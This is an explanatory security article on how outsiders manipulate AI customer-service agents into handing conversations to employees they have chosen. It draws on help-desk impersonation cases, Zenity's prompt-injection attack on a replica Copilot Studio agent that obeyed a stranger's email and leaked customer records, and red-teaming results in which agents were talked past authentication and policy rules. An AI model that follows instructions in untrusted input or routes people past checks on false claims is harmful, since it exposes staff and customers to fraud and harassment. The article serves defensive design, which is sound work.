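# Abuse of Human Handoffs in AI Customer-Service Agents, and the Checks Needed Before Routing to Staff

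## How an AI agent hands a customer to a member of staff

An AI customer-service agent is a program, built on a large language model, that answers a firm's customers by chat, email or phone. It accepts free text or speech, whereas older phone menus took key presses, and it can call software functions, known as tools, to look up an order or change a booking. When the agent cannot or should not finish a conversation, it decides that a person should take over, which is called escalation. In the handoff that follows, the conversation is sent with a note to a queue or an employee.

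NatWest, a British bank, has built such an agent for customers who report suspicious payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent asks questions until it can class a case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team gets it. A separate model detects conversations that should leave the chat, for instance because the customer seems vulnerable, and directs the customer to another route, such as a specialist team's phone line. The bank reports precision and recall above 90 per cent for these handoffs, meaning that more than nine in ten handoffs were correct and the system identified more than nine in ten of the conversations that needed one. The tests used both ordinary and hostile prompts, but the paper does not report handoff results separately for each, so the figures don't show how well the agent handles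 a sender who is trying to get a handoff that the bank would not want.

The concern here is the outside sender, meaning any person or automated program that writes to or calls the agent from outside the organisation, including customers, strangers and attackers. A stranger who wanted to reach a particular employee used to need a phone number or an address, and then had to get past a switchboard or a spam filter. An agent that can transfer conversations to staff may let the stranger reach that employee without the contact details and without passing those barriers.

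A hypothetical firm has ten support staff. In a normal hour, its agent passes them 80 legitimate handoffs, each of which takes one employee six minutes. These handoffs take up 480 of the 600 staff minutes available, leaving time for at most 20 more. The firm has also given the agent the names and roles of 40 employees, ten in support and 30 elsewhere, so that a customer can ask for the person who handled her invoice last week and be put through.

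### One handoff, from message to screen

A customer of this firm finds two charges for one order. She signs in on the website and opens the chat window. The later steps would be much the same if she had emailed or phoned. In Amazon Connect, the contact-centre software of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a single routing block serves voice, chat, email and internal tasks, according to AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer*. A careless setting in that block can therefore affect every channel that uses it.

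The model reads her message together with the firm's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may call. It looks up the order and finds both charges, but it has no tool for issuing refunds. She asks for a person. On many platforms, that request is enough to trigger escalation. Intercom's agent, Fin, escalates at once when a customer clearly asks for a human, according to Perrott in *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*. Anger or a conversation that goes in circles can also lead to escalation, though Fin may first try again or offer a transfer. Fin also offers a transfer when a customer demands a person straight after its greeting. Salesforce's voice agent, by default, escalates automatically when a caller explicitly asks for a human.

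To hand over a customer, the model produces a structured request containing the name of the escalation tool and a value for each of the tool's fields. Ordinary code carries out the request, because the model cannot transfer the conversation itself. A component called the router then picks the destination. In Amazon Connect, the router is a flowchart drawn up by an administrator. According to AWS's *Use agentic self-service*, the AI conversation ends, the software stores the tool's name and field values, and the flowchart then reads the name, sets a queue and transfers the customer to it.

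The customer arrives with a handoff note, which is the summary and data fields that the employee sees on opening the conversation. Amazon's flowchart can display the summary, the reason for the handoff and the customer's mood when the employee accepts the contact. According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, Fin by default writes a summary and adds it to a new conversation as an internal note. By the time the employee has read the note, checked the order and refunded one charge, six minutes have passed.

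### What goes into the escalation tool

A simple escalation tool for the example firm might have eight fields. For the customer with two charges they would look like this:

| Field | Value in this case | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Billing error", from a fixed list | Model |
| Urgency | "Normal", from a fixed list | Model |
| Summary | Two charges for one order; customer wants one refunded | Model |
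| Recipient | "Billing", or an employee's name | Model |
| Conversation number | Assigned when the chat opened | Code |
| Channel and time | Chat, 10:14 | Code |
| Account | The account she signed in to | Code |
| Verification level | Signed in | Code |

The verification level records how far the firm has established who the sender is. Code reads the verification level and the account from the login session, so nothing the sender writes can change them. The model works out the reason, urgency, summary and recipient from her messages, and she can change these by wording her messages differently.

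Commercial tools partly resemble this one. AWS's sample has four required fields, all filled in by the model: a reason from six categories, a summary of up to 500 characters, the customer's intent in a brief phrase, and a mood (positive, neutral or frustrated). Fixed lists keep out unexpected values, but the model can still choose a wrong one, and a sender who describes an emergency may well get the label that goes with it. AWS cautions that AI agents can tend to take customers' claims at face value, and it advises builders to have the agent check them against actual data before it acts. That works for a duplicate charge but helps less with a claim such as "Jane asked me to call her back", unless Jane kept a record.

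Intercom offers a simpler API call for developers who run their own agent alongside Fin. The call requires either a conversation number or a user, and it accepts up to 10,000 characters of free text as background for the employee. It has no field for a recipient.

A field filled by code is not necessarily trustworthy, because the code may simply copy what the customer wrote. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, passes a set of variables along with each handoff. Some are technical, such as the conversation number. Others hold the customer's latest phrases and the last topic that the customer's words triggered. Microsoft lists the phrases and the topic as material for both routing the conversation and briefing the employee.

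### How a named employee becomes the destination

The ordinary destination is a role queue, a shared one such as "billing" that whoever is on duty works through. Amazon Connect typically relied on these until December 2018, when 

AWS (2018) announced a personal queue for every employee. One suggested use was to look up a caller's phone number and send them back to the employee they last spoke with. AWS's current instructions, *Transfer contacts to a specific agent in Amazon Connect*, add the example of a firm that sends all billing questions to Jane. An administrator can pick Jane's user name from a list or have the flowchart read it from a stored value. The underlying command, described in AWS's *UpdateContactTargetQueue*, likewise accepts either a queue or an employee, each fixed in advance or taken from a variable.

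The variable is where an outside sender can come in. Amazon's sample escalation tool has no recipient field, but AWS lets builders define tools with fields of their own, and the flowchart can copy those fields into stored values. A builder who adds a recipient field and connects it to the setting for a single employee has let the model choose that employee on the strength of what the sender wrote. AWS does not recommend this arrangement. Its instructions ask only that the stored value be an employee's user name or ID, and any check on whether this sender may reach Jane is left for the firm to add. The example firm has connected its agent in this way, without such a check, and all 40 employees have the permission they need to receive contacts. (Where an employee lacks that permission, AWS notes, nobody can ever handle the contact, which is a poor result for an honest customer.)

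Intercom separates the decision to escalate from the choice of destination. Escalation rules and guidance determine when Fin escalates, but Perrott states that they cannot specify a teammate or an inbox. A separate workflow chooses the destination. Fitzgerald's *Assign conversations to teammates and teams* explains that workflow rules can assign a conversation to a team or one teammate according to the customer's plan, the language or the content of the message. One example sends customers on the Lite plan who mention an upgrade to the Customer Success team. The sender's wording can therefore affect where the conversation goes, but only among destinations an administrator has already set. In Zendesk, the builder also sets the destination, which is a team or, if the handoff goes by email, possibly an individual. In Salesforce, an administrator attaches the agent to a flow that routes the conversation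 to a representative, according to Salesforce's *Create a Sample Outbound Flow for Agentforce Service Agents*.

Microsoft's Dynamics 365 chooses named employees from customer records. A manager can list up to three preferred representatives for a customer, and the system looks for one of them once it has identified who is calling or writing. According to Microsoft's *Configure routing to preferred representatives*, the system then skips its checks on capacity and skills. The sender's wording matters much less here than the identification, because anyone who passes for the customer gets the customer's representative, even a busy one. Amazon Connect can go further for phone calls. AWS describes a block that puts a call through to an employee's personal extension while the employee is on another call. A handoff to a named person lacks the protection of a role queue, which spreads work over the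 people on duty, and this is a reason to be stricter about who can obtain one.

### The agent as a confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it has more authority than its user and the user gets it to exercise that authority for them. A hotel porter with a master key can be misused in the same way. Suppose a guest staying in room 214 says that he has locked himself out of room 212, and the porter believes him and opens the door. The porter has used an authority over every room on the word of someone with a right to only one.

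The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company but no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

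The example firm's agent has the same defect. The firm gave it the staff list and the power to route a conversation to any of 40 people, but the request comes from the sender. When the recipient field reads "Jane", it doesn't show whether her name came from the firm's policy or the sender's insistence. Hardy's remedy was to replace names with what he calls capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that a name alone could not open a file. The nearest equivalent for a handoff would be a reply link that Jane sends to one customer about one case, since the link both points to her and shows that she agreed to hear from that customer.

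Language models make the problem harder because they receive their instructions and the sender's message as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable". It argues that better prompts and filters can lower the risk but cannot remove it, so ordinary code has to limit what the agent can do. It judges the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At the example firm, a stranger with that access could put a conversation, marked urgent, in front of any of 40 employees.

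David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule suits a refund tool well but is harder to apply to a handoff. A stranger has no prior right to an employee's time, yet the firm runs the agent partly so that strangers can get help, so somebody has to decide what a stranger's privileges are.

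### Three questions for each handoff

That decision breaks down into three questions. Who is the sender? What may that sender ask for? Whom may that sender reach?

The firm must decide separately who a customer is, what she may ask for and which staff she may reach. The customer with two charges has signed in, so the firm has good grounds to think it knows who she is. She may ask for her money back, but not for another customer's address. She may reach the billing queue, and perhaps the employee who already has her case, but being a genuine customer does not entitle her to reach the finance director. Someone else might give her name without signing in and ask how refunds work. The firm does not know who this person is, but it can still answer, or let an employee answer, because the request needs no proof of identity.

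When Dynamics 365 matches a sender to a customer record with a preferred representative, it also uses that match to decide whom the sender reaches, so an error in identifying the sender also causes an error in access. The example firm's agent, by contrast, knows who the customer is from her login session but has no routing table (a list of the destinations open to each kind of sender), so it treats her request for a named employee as sufficient reason to connect her.

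## What an outsider gains by reaching an employee through the agent

Most people who ask the example firm's agent for an employee by name have an ordinary reason. But suppose a stranger wants to steal the firm's money and has found out that Omar, one of the 30 employees outside support, pays the suppliers' invoices. The stranger writes that he works for a packaging supplier, that it has changed banks, and that Friday's payment should go to the new account.

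### The same text by email and by handoff

To send this as a cold email, the stranger first needs Omar's address. The firm's mail filter then examines the message, typically checking whether it came from the domain in the sender's address and whether its links or wording resemble known spam. If it gets through, Omar's mail program may show a banner warning that it came from outside the firm. Omar can also compare the sender's address with the one on the supplier's earlier emails. A stranger who phones instead may reach a receptionist who asks what the call is about and offers to take a message.

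An outsider using the chat window needs only an employee's name, such as "Omar", and the chat doesn't pass through the mail filter. The model puts "Omar" in the recipient field, and the router sends the chat to Omar, who gets a notification from software he signs in to with his work account. If the agent also answers email, the filter may scan the message on its way in, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

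| What Omar can look at | Cold email | Handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An outside address, perhaps under a warning banner | The firm's own contact-centre software |
| Sender | An address he can compare with earlier mail | A name the sender typed, unless he signed in |
| Wording | The stranger's own, with any oddities | The model's summary, in tidy business prose |
| Urgency | The stranger's claim | A label on the firm's own form |
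| What Omar does with it | He may ignore it | It is an open case, and the firm expects an answer |

The handoff doesn't show the banner, the unfamiliar address or the awkward phrasing. The summary may also state the claim as fact, changing "he says the supplier has changed banks" to "supplier has changed banks". The request itself is still suspicious, and Omar can still phone the supplier on a number he already has. A handoff could even warn him better than an email would if the note displayed the word "unverified" from the field that code fills in. Only an experiment could show how much more often an employee in Omar's position would comply. The effect is probably weaker among the ten support staff, who deal with strangers all day and have no reason to think that a handoff comes from a colleague.

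An outsider who reaches an employee through a handoff does not need to imitate the company's support system, because the message arrives through it. Attackers already go to some trouble to look like part of such systems. Larsen's *Tracking the Raccoon* describes a group that Google's threat analysts track as UNC6783. The group's fake login pages often had addresses that combined the target company's name with that of Zendesk, a maker of customer-support software.

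### Names and roles

The stranger first needed Omar's name, and the agent might have supplied it. The agent has the staff list, so it may answer a caller who asks who handles supplier payments. Telling it to keep the list private would help only partly, because its behaviour also reveals names. If it offers to connect a caller to Omar but cannot find an Oscar, the caller learns which of the two works there. If it replies that Omar is back on Monday, the caller also learns that he is away until then.

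Criminals work to collect such details. Scattered Spider, a group that extorts large companies, searches business websites to work out individual employees' roles, according to *Scattered Spider* (2023, revised July 2025), an advisory by the FBI, CISA and Canadian, Australian and British agencies. The group first calls to learn what steps a help desk requires for a password reset. In later calls it gathers the necessary details about one employee, then asks the help desk for the reset. The group reportedly used LinkedIn to find an employee before the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts (Infosecurity Magazine, *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook*).

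Attackers sometimes need very little research to deceive an employee. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) covers cases that Cisco Talos, a security company's incident-response team, handled in the third quarter of 2026. The attackers posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to open remote-access sessions. They appeared to know names, email addresses and how IT support usually works, but Aliza Johnson of Talos saw no clear evidence of deeper research into the victims. They also didn't concentrate on senior or technical people. If the example firm hid only its finance director's name from the agent, most of the useful names would still be exposed.

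The agent can reveal who handles which customer, information that public profiles seldom include. It adds less when an outsider only wants to identify staff, since many firms' employees are on LinkedIn. Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a security company, tried to extract these customer assignments from a simplified copy they had built of a customer-service agent. The consultancy McKinsey had created the original with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). The copy monitored a shared mailbox and routed each request to the responsible employee. It identified that employee from a file naming the support representative for every account, as Cloud Security Alliance's *A Copilot Studio Story Discovery Phase in AI Agents* explains.

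The researchers wrote to the mailbox and got the agent to email them the names of its files. They then tried to extract the whole file of account owners, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the attack also obtained entire customer records. The agent had followed instructions in a stranger's email as if they came from the firm, and had sent its answers to the stranger. Office 365 for IT Pros, which says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, found this one sobering. The researchers attacked their own copy of McKinsey's agent, so the test shows that such a design can fail, but not whether McKinsey's own agent would have.

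### A person who can do what the agent cannot

An agent without a refund tool cannot pay a refund, however the sender words the request, but the employee who receives the handoff can. At the example firm, support staff can also look up a customer's address and reset a login, and Omar can change the account that receives a supplier's payments. David C's advice to limit an agent's tools therefore protects the firm only until the handoff. After that, what the sender can obtain depends on the employee's permissions and judgement. An employee may well notice a lie that the model missed. But she may also grant a request because she feels sorry for the sender or wants to get to the next case, and the sender has several minutes to persuade her.

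Documented intrusions show what an outsider can gain from one such conversation. The ones described below all involved human help desks or direct contact with employees, and none involved an AI handoff.

The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit, and its claims are allegations. In July 2025, Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk. Clorox alleges, as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, that a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password for Okta, a login service, on 11 August 2023. The caller said he had no password for the company's private network either, and the help-desk worker allegedly reset both. The worker also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity (such as a code on a phone) that should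 stop someone who has only the password. In further calls that day, according to the complaint, the caller obtained more resets and had the phone number for text-message codes changed.

According to Clorox, the help desk never checked the intruder's identity, although its rules required a check. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the complaint that allegedly show staff complying without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name. The intruder then used the access to learn about the company and picked out an employee in IT security. Clorox alleges that two more calls to the same desk gave him that employee's account and privileged access to the network.

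Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. It puts its losses at $380 million, including $49 million to repair the damage. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and blames Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed. The court has yet to decide the facts of the calls.

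Marks & Spencer is one of two British retailers that have described their own intrusions to Parliament. Its chairman, Archie Norman, said in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that attackers got in on 17 April 2025 by "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person and using that person's details. Part of the entry involved a third party, and Norman did not say what the deceived person did for the attackers. The company noticed the intrusion on 19 April and estimated its lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Some of that loss came from its decision to shut down systems as a defence.

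The Co-op's intruder also posed as a colleague, and he answered several security questions correctly before gaining access to the account. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital and information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that misuse of the account began on 25 April, about an hour after the reset, and that the company's systems raised an alert within minutes. The attackers still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth, but they could not deploy ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Because the Co-op kept its networks well separated, online sales and shop payments continued, though staff needed about two weeks to restore the affected service.

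Both retailers fell to impersonation in the same month, and much of the difference in outcome probably came from how soon they noticed and how far the intruder could move. Some intrusions stop earlier. In August 2026 an employee of ReliaQuest, a security company, gave attackers a password. Markovic (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* that the company confirmed a breach attempt but disputed the attackers' claim that they got any further. By contrast, Help Net Security reports that in one of the Talos cases, a single remote-access session that began with a phone call led to ransomware and several days of data theft.

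### How far the help-desk cases apply

None of these sums estimates the cost of a bad handoff. The callers in the Clorox and Co-op cases claimed to be colleagues and wanted an employee's access to the company's network. Someone who reaches staff through a customer-service agent usually claims to be a customer. If a support worker believes him, he may get into one customer's account, which is serious for that customer but does not halt the company's production. The help desks also already had to take calls from people they could not see, so the callers would have gained little from an agent that could route them past the switchboard.

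A support worker, like a help-desk worker, has the job of helping people who are locked out, and may have only their answers to go by. At the Co-op, an impostor gave the right answers. A note that lists a customer's correct date of birth and last order could also reassure a support worker who is dealing with an impostor. The example firm's agent can even put such a caller through to the 30 people outside support, who may never have had to ask a stranger for proof of identity.

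Attackers can also steal a support worker's own login, which puts the firm's network at risk. In the campaign that Larsen describes, they used live chat to steer employees to fake login pages. Their software was designed to get around ordinary multi-factor authentication, after which they could register their own devices and keep their access. The group targeted several dozen companies, though Larsen doesn't say how many it breached. It aimed mainly at outsourcing companies that work for larger firms, and sometimes at those firms' own support and help-desk staff. An AI agent that hands users over to employees by live chat would give attackers the contact this method needs.

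Attackers can also achieve this by phone. National Law Review's *Call Center Attacks* describes attackers who pose as IT staff and trick call-centre employees into entering their passwords and codes on imitation company pages. After one such attack, an advertising-technology company reported that the attackers had obtained customer information.

### One employee's time

Some senders only want a particular employee's attention. A former partner might use the agent to keep contacting an employee who has blocked his number and email address. His messages still reach her because they arrive through her employer's software, and her job requires her to open them. If the agent announces who is taking over the conversation, he also learns when she is at work. A customer with a grudge about a refused refund could similarly pursue the employee who refused it.

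It takes few messages to use up one person's time. The example firm's 80 ordinary handoffs an hour come to eight for each of the ten support employees, or 48 minutes of work. That leaves Jane, if she is one of the ten, 12 minutes, enough for two more. A third extra handoff addressed to her means that she cannot finish within the hour, whereas the shared queue could absorb 20. Someone watching only the total would see a team with time to spare. (Flooding the whole team is a separate problem and takes far more messages.)

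Phone transfers may be worse where they can interrupt a call Jane is already on. The sender does not have to deceive anyone to reach her. He may be a real customer with a real complaint, signed in under his own name. Knowing who he is would make it easier to stop him later, but would not by itself keep him from reaching her.

### What the public record contains

There appears to be no public report of an AI agent's handoff connecting an intruder to an employee the intruder had chosen. The closest real case is the campaign Larsen describes, in which attackers reached support staff through live chat, but he does not mention an AI agent. Zenity tested an agent that routed messages to named representatives, but the researchers had built the agent for the test, and the result they reported was stolen data.

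Other work shows that outsiders can misuse AI support agents without reaching an employee. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* describes research that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. By emailing chatbots, he earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. The payments suggest that companies accepted the flaws as real. Cloud Security Alliance's *Helpdesk Hijack* (2026) reports that criminals used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts in mid-2026.

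The lack of reported handoff cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. A firm investigating a stolen password will focus on the conversation in which the employee gave it away, and may never publish how the attacker reached her. An employee harassed through an agent would probably report it to a manager or the personnel department, and a stranger who only collects names leaves a record that looks like an ordinary customer chat.

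## How a sender gets the agent to escalate, and to a chosen person

The stranger posing as a packaging supplier needs the agent to escalate and to choose Omar. The model bases both decisions on a conversation that the stranger partly writes. Some vendors also publish the conditions under which their agents escalate.

### Triggers that a sender can produce

The simplest way to trigger a handoff is to ask for a person, which a stranger can do as easily as a customer. Some designs do not act on a single request. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which code keeps a running record of clarifications and requests for a person, and a fixed rule then decides whether a handoff is appropriate. The rule prevents handoffs over a stray word, but a sender who knows about it may only have to ask again.

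*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Each chat handled by the AI had a worker assigned to supervise it, and monitoring software called in that worker when the problem was beyond the AI or the customer sounded frustrated. A sender can fake frustration, but on Taobao this would not have let him choose the worker. After handoffs caused by frustration, workers sent fewer messages and did less to look for information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to timing, because the worker often stepped in only once the frustration had built up. The experiment did not examine faked frustration. A worker who makes less effort might check a false story less carefully, or might just refuse sooner.

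A firm also has good reason to escalate when a customer mentions a lawyer, an injury or suicide. At the example firm, a false alarm takes six minutes of an employee's time, while missing a real case could lead to a lawsuit or a death. The firm will sensibly accept many false alarms, which makes it easier for a sender to reach staff by lying about one of these things.

Low confidence on the model's part is a less obvious trigger. *Act or Escalate* (2026) treats escalation as a choice between two costs. Let W be the cost of a wrong action, L the labour cost of a handoff, and p the probability that the model is right. Acting alone then costs (1 − p) × W on average, so a handoff is cheaper when

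(1 − p) × W > L.

If a wrong refund costs £60 and six minutes of staff time cost £3, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure. A sender can make escalation more likely by giving contradictory details, which lowers p, the agent's chance of being right, or by describing an emergency, which raises W, the cost of a mistake. *Act or Escalate* reports that models also misjudge p, and that whether they overestimate or underestimate it depends on the model and the subject. Further training brought one model's decisions close to the optimum. This helps with honest requests but does little against a sender who muddles his request on purpose, because the request really is uncertain and the formula therefore favours a handoff.

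Finally, a sender can claim to be someone the firm would not want to keep waiting, such as a police officer, a journalist or a large client. The agent usually cannot check the claim, and offending a real police officer looks worse than wasting an employee's time. Honest people set off all of these triggers with the same words, so removing the triggers would leave customers who need help unable to reach staff. A trigger can show that a conversation needs a person, but it does not verify the sender's identity.

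### Steering the handoff to one person

Once the agent decides to escalate, the sender can try to influence who receives the conversation. At the example firm, he can do this just by writing "Omar".

An agent that ignores an employee's name on its own may still respond if the sender claims a relationship with that employee. "Jane asked me to call her back" sounds like background information, and a firm that likes to reconnect customers with the employee who knows their case has a reason to act on it. The claim alone has no effect if the software takes the relationship from a customer record, as Dynamics 365 does.

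A sender can also reach a chosen person without naming them, by writing about a topic that person handles. If Omar is the only person who pays suppliers, a message about a supplier's bank account will probably go to him. This can work even on a platform like Intercom's, where the model does not pick the recipient, because the administrator's rule sends messages on that topic to him. Such rules therefore stop a sender from steering the message with a name or a claimed relationship, but not with a well-chosen topic. Small firms are more exposed than large ones because one employee is more likely to cover a whole subject alone. The message alone does not show that it is an attack, because a real supplier with a new bank account would write much the same one.

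### The mathematical version

Researchers have studied the same problem as "learning to defer", in which a system learns to send each case to a model or to one of several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) define attacks on the part that chooses where each case goes in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*.

Call the input x. Number the possible destinations from 0 to J, where 0 is the model and 1 to J are the experts. The router gives each destination j a score, r(x, j), and sends the input to the one with the highest score:

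r(x) = arg max over j of r(x, j).

The attacker replaces the input x with an altered input x′, which must stay close to the original, so that ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ γ. Here ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the distance between the two inputs, p determines how that distance is measured, and γ is the largest distance allowed.

Two more quantities are needed. The cost cⱼ is what the system loses by letting destination j decide, counting its errors and, for an expert, a consultation fee. The weight τⱼ is the sum of the costs of all the *other* destinations, so it is large when j is a comparatively good choice. The penalty Φ(r, x, j) is small when the router clearly prefers j and large when it prefers another destination. In the experiments it was

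Φ(r, x, j) = log(1 + Σ exp(r(x, k) − r(x, j))),

with the sum running over every destination k other than j. A router in training tries to make Σⱼ τⱼ Φ(r, x, j) small. In the untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the x′ that makes Σⱼ τⱼ Φ(r, x′, j) as large as possible, which pushes the case away from the destinations that would handle it well. In the targeted attack, he picks a destination t and looks for the x′ that makes τₜ Φ(r, x′, t) as small as possible. Since τₜ depends only on the original input, it stays fixed, and all he is doing is raising t's score relative to the rest.

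Suppose a router can send a message only to billing or to Jane, and scores it 2.0 for billing and 1.2 for Jane. The router sends the message to billing, and the penalty for Jane is log(1 + e^0.8), or about 1.17. If the sender alters the message so that it scores 2.1 for Jane and still 2.0 for billing, the penalty falls to about 0.64 and the router sends it to Jane.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. They simulated the three experts, each of which was right 94 per cent of the time on its assigned categories and guessed on the others. Expert 3 had only five categories. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over four runs, for a router trained by an earlier method and for one trained with the paper's proposed defence.

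| Attack | Earlier router | Defended router | Chosen destination working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 67.0 | – |
| Untargeted | 17.2 | 49.8 | – |
| Steered to the model | 61.1 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Steered to expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Steered to expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 45.1 |
| Steered to expert 3 | 13.4 | 64.8 | 5.8 |

For the first three destinations, the steered system was almost exactly as accurate as the chosen destination alone, which suggests that nearly every image went where the attacker wanted. Steering to expert 3 did the most damage because that expert knew the least. The defence removed most of the harm but lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points when nobody was attacking. Attacks on two other tasks, predicting house prices and finding objects in photographs, also did serious damage to undefended routers.

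These numbers do not carry over to a chat window. The image attacks make tiny changes. When training the defence, Montreuil and colleagues allowed each colour value to move by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker finds such changes by using the router's internal workings to calculate how each pixel affects the scores. An outsider writing to the example firm cannot do that, so he tries out sentences instead, and his message need not stay within a limit γ of an original one. The experts in the experiments also judged the unaltered image, whereas Jane reads the same misleading story that the router received.

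The defence applies even less well here. It teaches the router to give nearly identical inputs nearly identical scores. "Jane asked me to call her back" is the same text whether it is true or false, so training on the text cannot separate honest senders from liars. The more general part of the result does apply. A router can perform well on ordinary traffic and still be easy to steer, and the damage depends on which expert the attacker picks. Montreuil and colleagues suggest money as one motive, for example where an expert is paid per case and the attacker gets a share. An outsider who writes to Omar has a different motive but also picks a particular person.

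### Zenity's replica agent and its successors

There may be few checks between an incoming email and an agent's tools, as Zenity showed in 2025 when it attacked its copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent. The agent disclosed which tools it had as well as the customer records, and no employee had to approve any step. In *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (Wagenseil, 2025), Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity says that builders often filter what enters the agent and what leaves it, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". An escalation tool is exposed in the same way. A filter that looks for hostile instructions is unlikely to stop a polite request for Omar, and nothing afterwards checks whether the sender is entitled to what the tool call requests.

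*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the records came from a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment. Microsoft changed Copilot Studio so that the prompts no longer worked and paid Zenity a bounty. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told the audience that an attacker could bypass the block by rewording the instructions. Zenity, which sells security for such agents, also warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar attacks. Mitchell does not report how the company arrived at that number.

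Newer agents seem to resist persuasion better, though the evidence concerns forbidden refunds and bookings more than handoffs. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker called CRAFT, which reads the agent's policy and invents a false premise to fit it. Against an airline agent running on GPT-4o, CRAFT obtained a forbidden action in 70.0 per cent of trials. A simulated customer who simply asked for the action succeeded in 42.5 per cent, and one who used emotional pressure in 50.0 per cent. A false claim fitted to the policy thus helped much more than emotional pressure did. The same may well hold for handoffs, in which case a believable story about Jane's callback would work better than an emotional appeal. In simulated shop conversations, the agents had a plain rule to authenticate the customer before any sensitive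 action, but CRAFT got past it in 6.7 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and in up to 46.7 per cent with a Qwen model.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) reported that CRAFT succeeded in 20.0 per cent of trials against a plain agent. Adding a guard that checks actions against the policy cut this to 12.5 per cent. A guide that covers the whole workflow and requires evidence from the agent's tools cut it to 8.7 per cent, probably because a customer's unsupported claim could no longer satisfy a condition. The models differ from those of 2025, so the fall from 70 to 20 per cent is only a rough sign of progress. Even 8.7 per cent is a high rate, because a sender can repeat the attack for free.

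Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 scripts for extracting undeserved refunds and similar favours on five models, including GPT-5, and found airline support the easiest of ten industries to exploit. The most consistently effective scripts relied on the agent judging each part of a request separately. Zhang scored only the first reply, and the models had no tools, so the results don't show whether a deployed agent would carry out what it agreed to.

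### How researchers score escalation

τ-bench, a widely used family of tests, puts an agent in a simulated airline, shop or bank with tools, a policy and a customer played by another model. Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, turned the bank version into a test of fraud. The agent has 17 tools, one of which passes the customer to a human. A correct response to an attack may be a refusal or an escalation, but an escalation has to give the right reason, because a wrong one can mislead the employee who receives it.

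Four agents faced 107 attacks each. The best, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, defended against 64.5 per cent, and the weakest, on gpt-oss-120b, against 49.5 per cent. In those runs the agents received the relevant policy documents. When the Gemini agent had to find them itself, its score dropped to 51.0 per cent. The agents did comparatively well against the nine attacks that relied on false authority, urgency, sympathy or pressure to escalate, each defending against six to eight. Pai and Xian ran each attack once and had a language model grade the results. They also included no honest customers, so sending too many of them to staff would not lower an agent's score.

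Under this scoring method, handing a suspicious conversation to an employee counts as a safe outcome. That makes sense when the attacker wants the agent to move money. But when he wants to talk to Omar, an escalation scored as a successful defence may give him what he wanted, so the score needs to record where the agent sent the conversation.

Some newer tests treat a transfer as a distinct result. The contact-centre test in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) lets the judge mark a customer's task as "appropriately transferred", separately from success or failure. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, each simulated caller has instructions on whether to seek or accept a transfer. A caller instructed to avoid a transfer must decline if the agent offers one, so the agent cannot simply pass a difficult call to a human.

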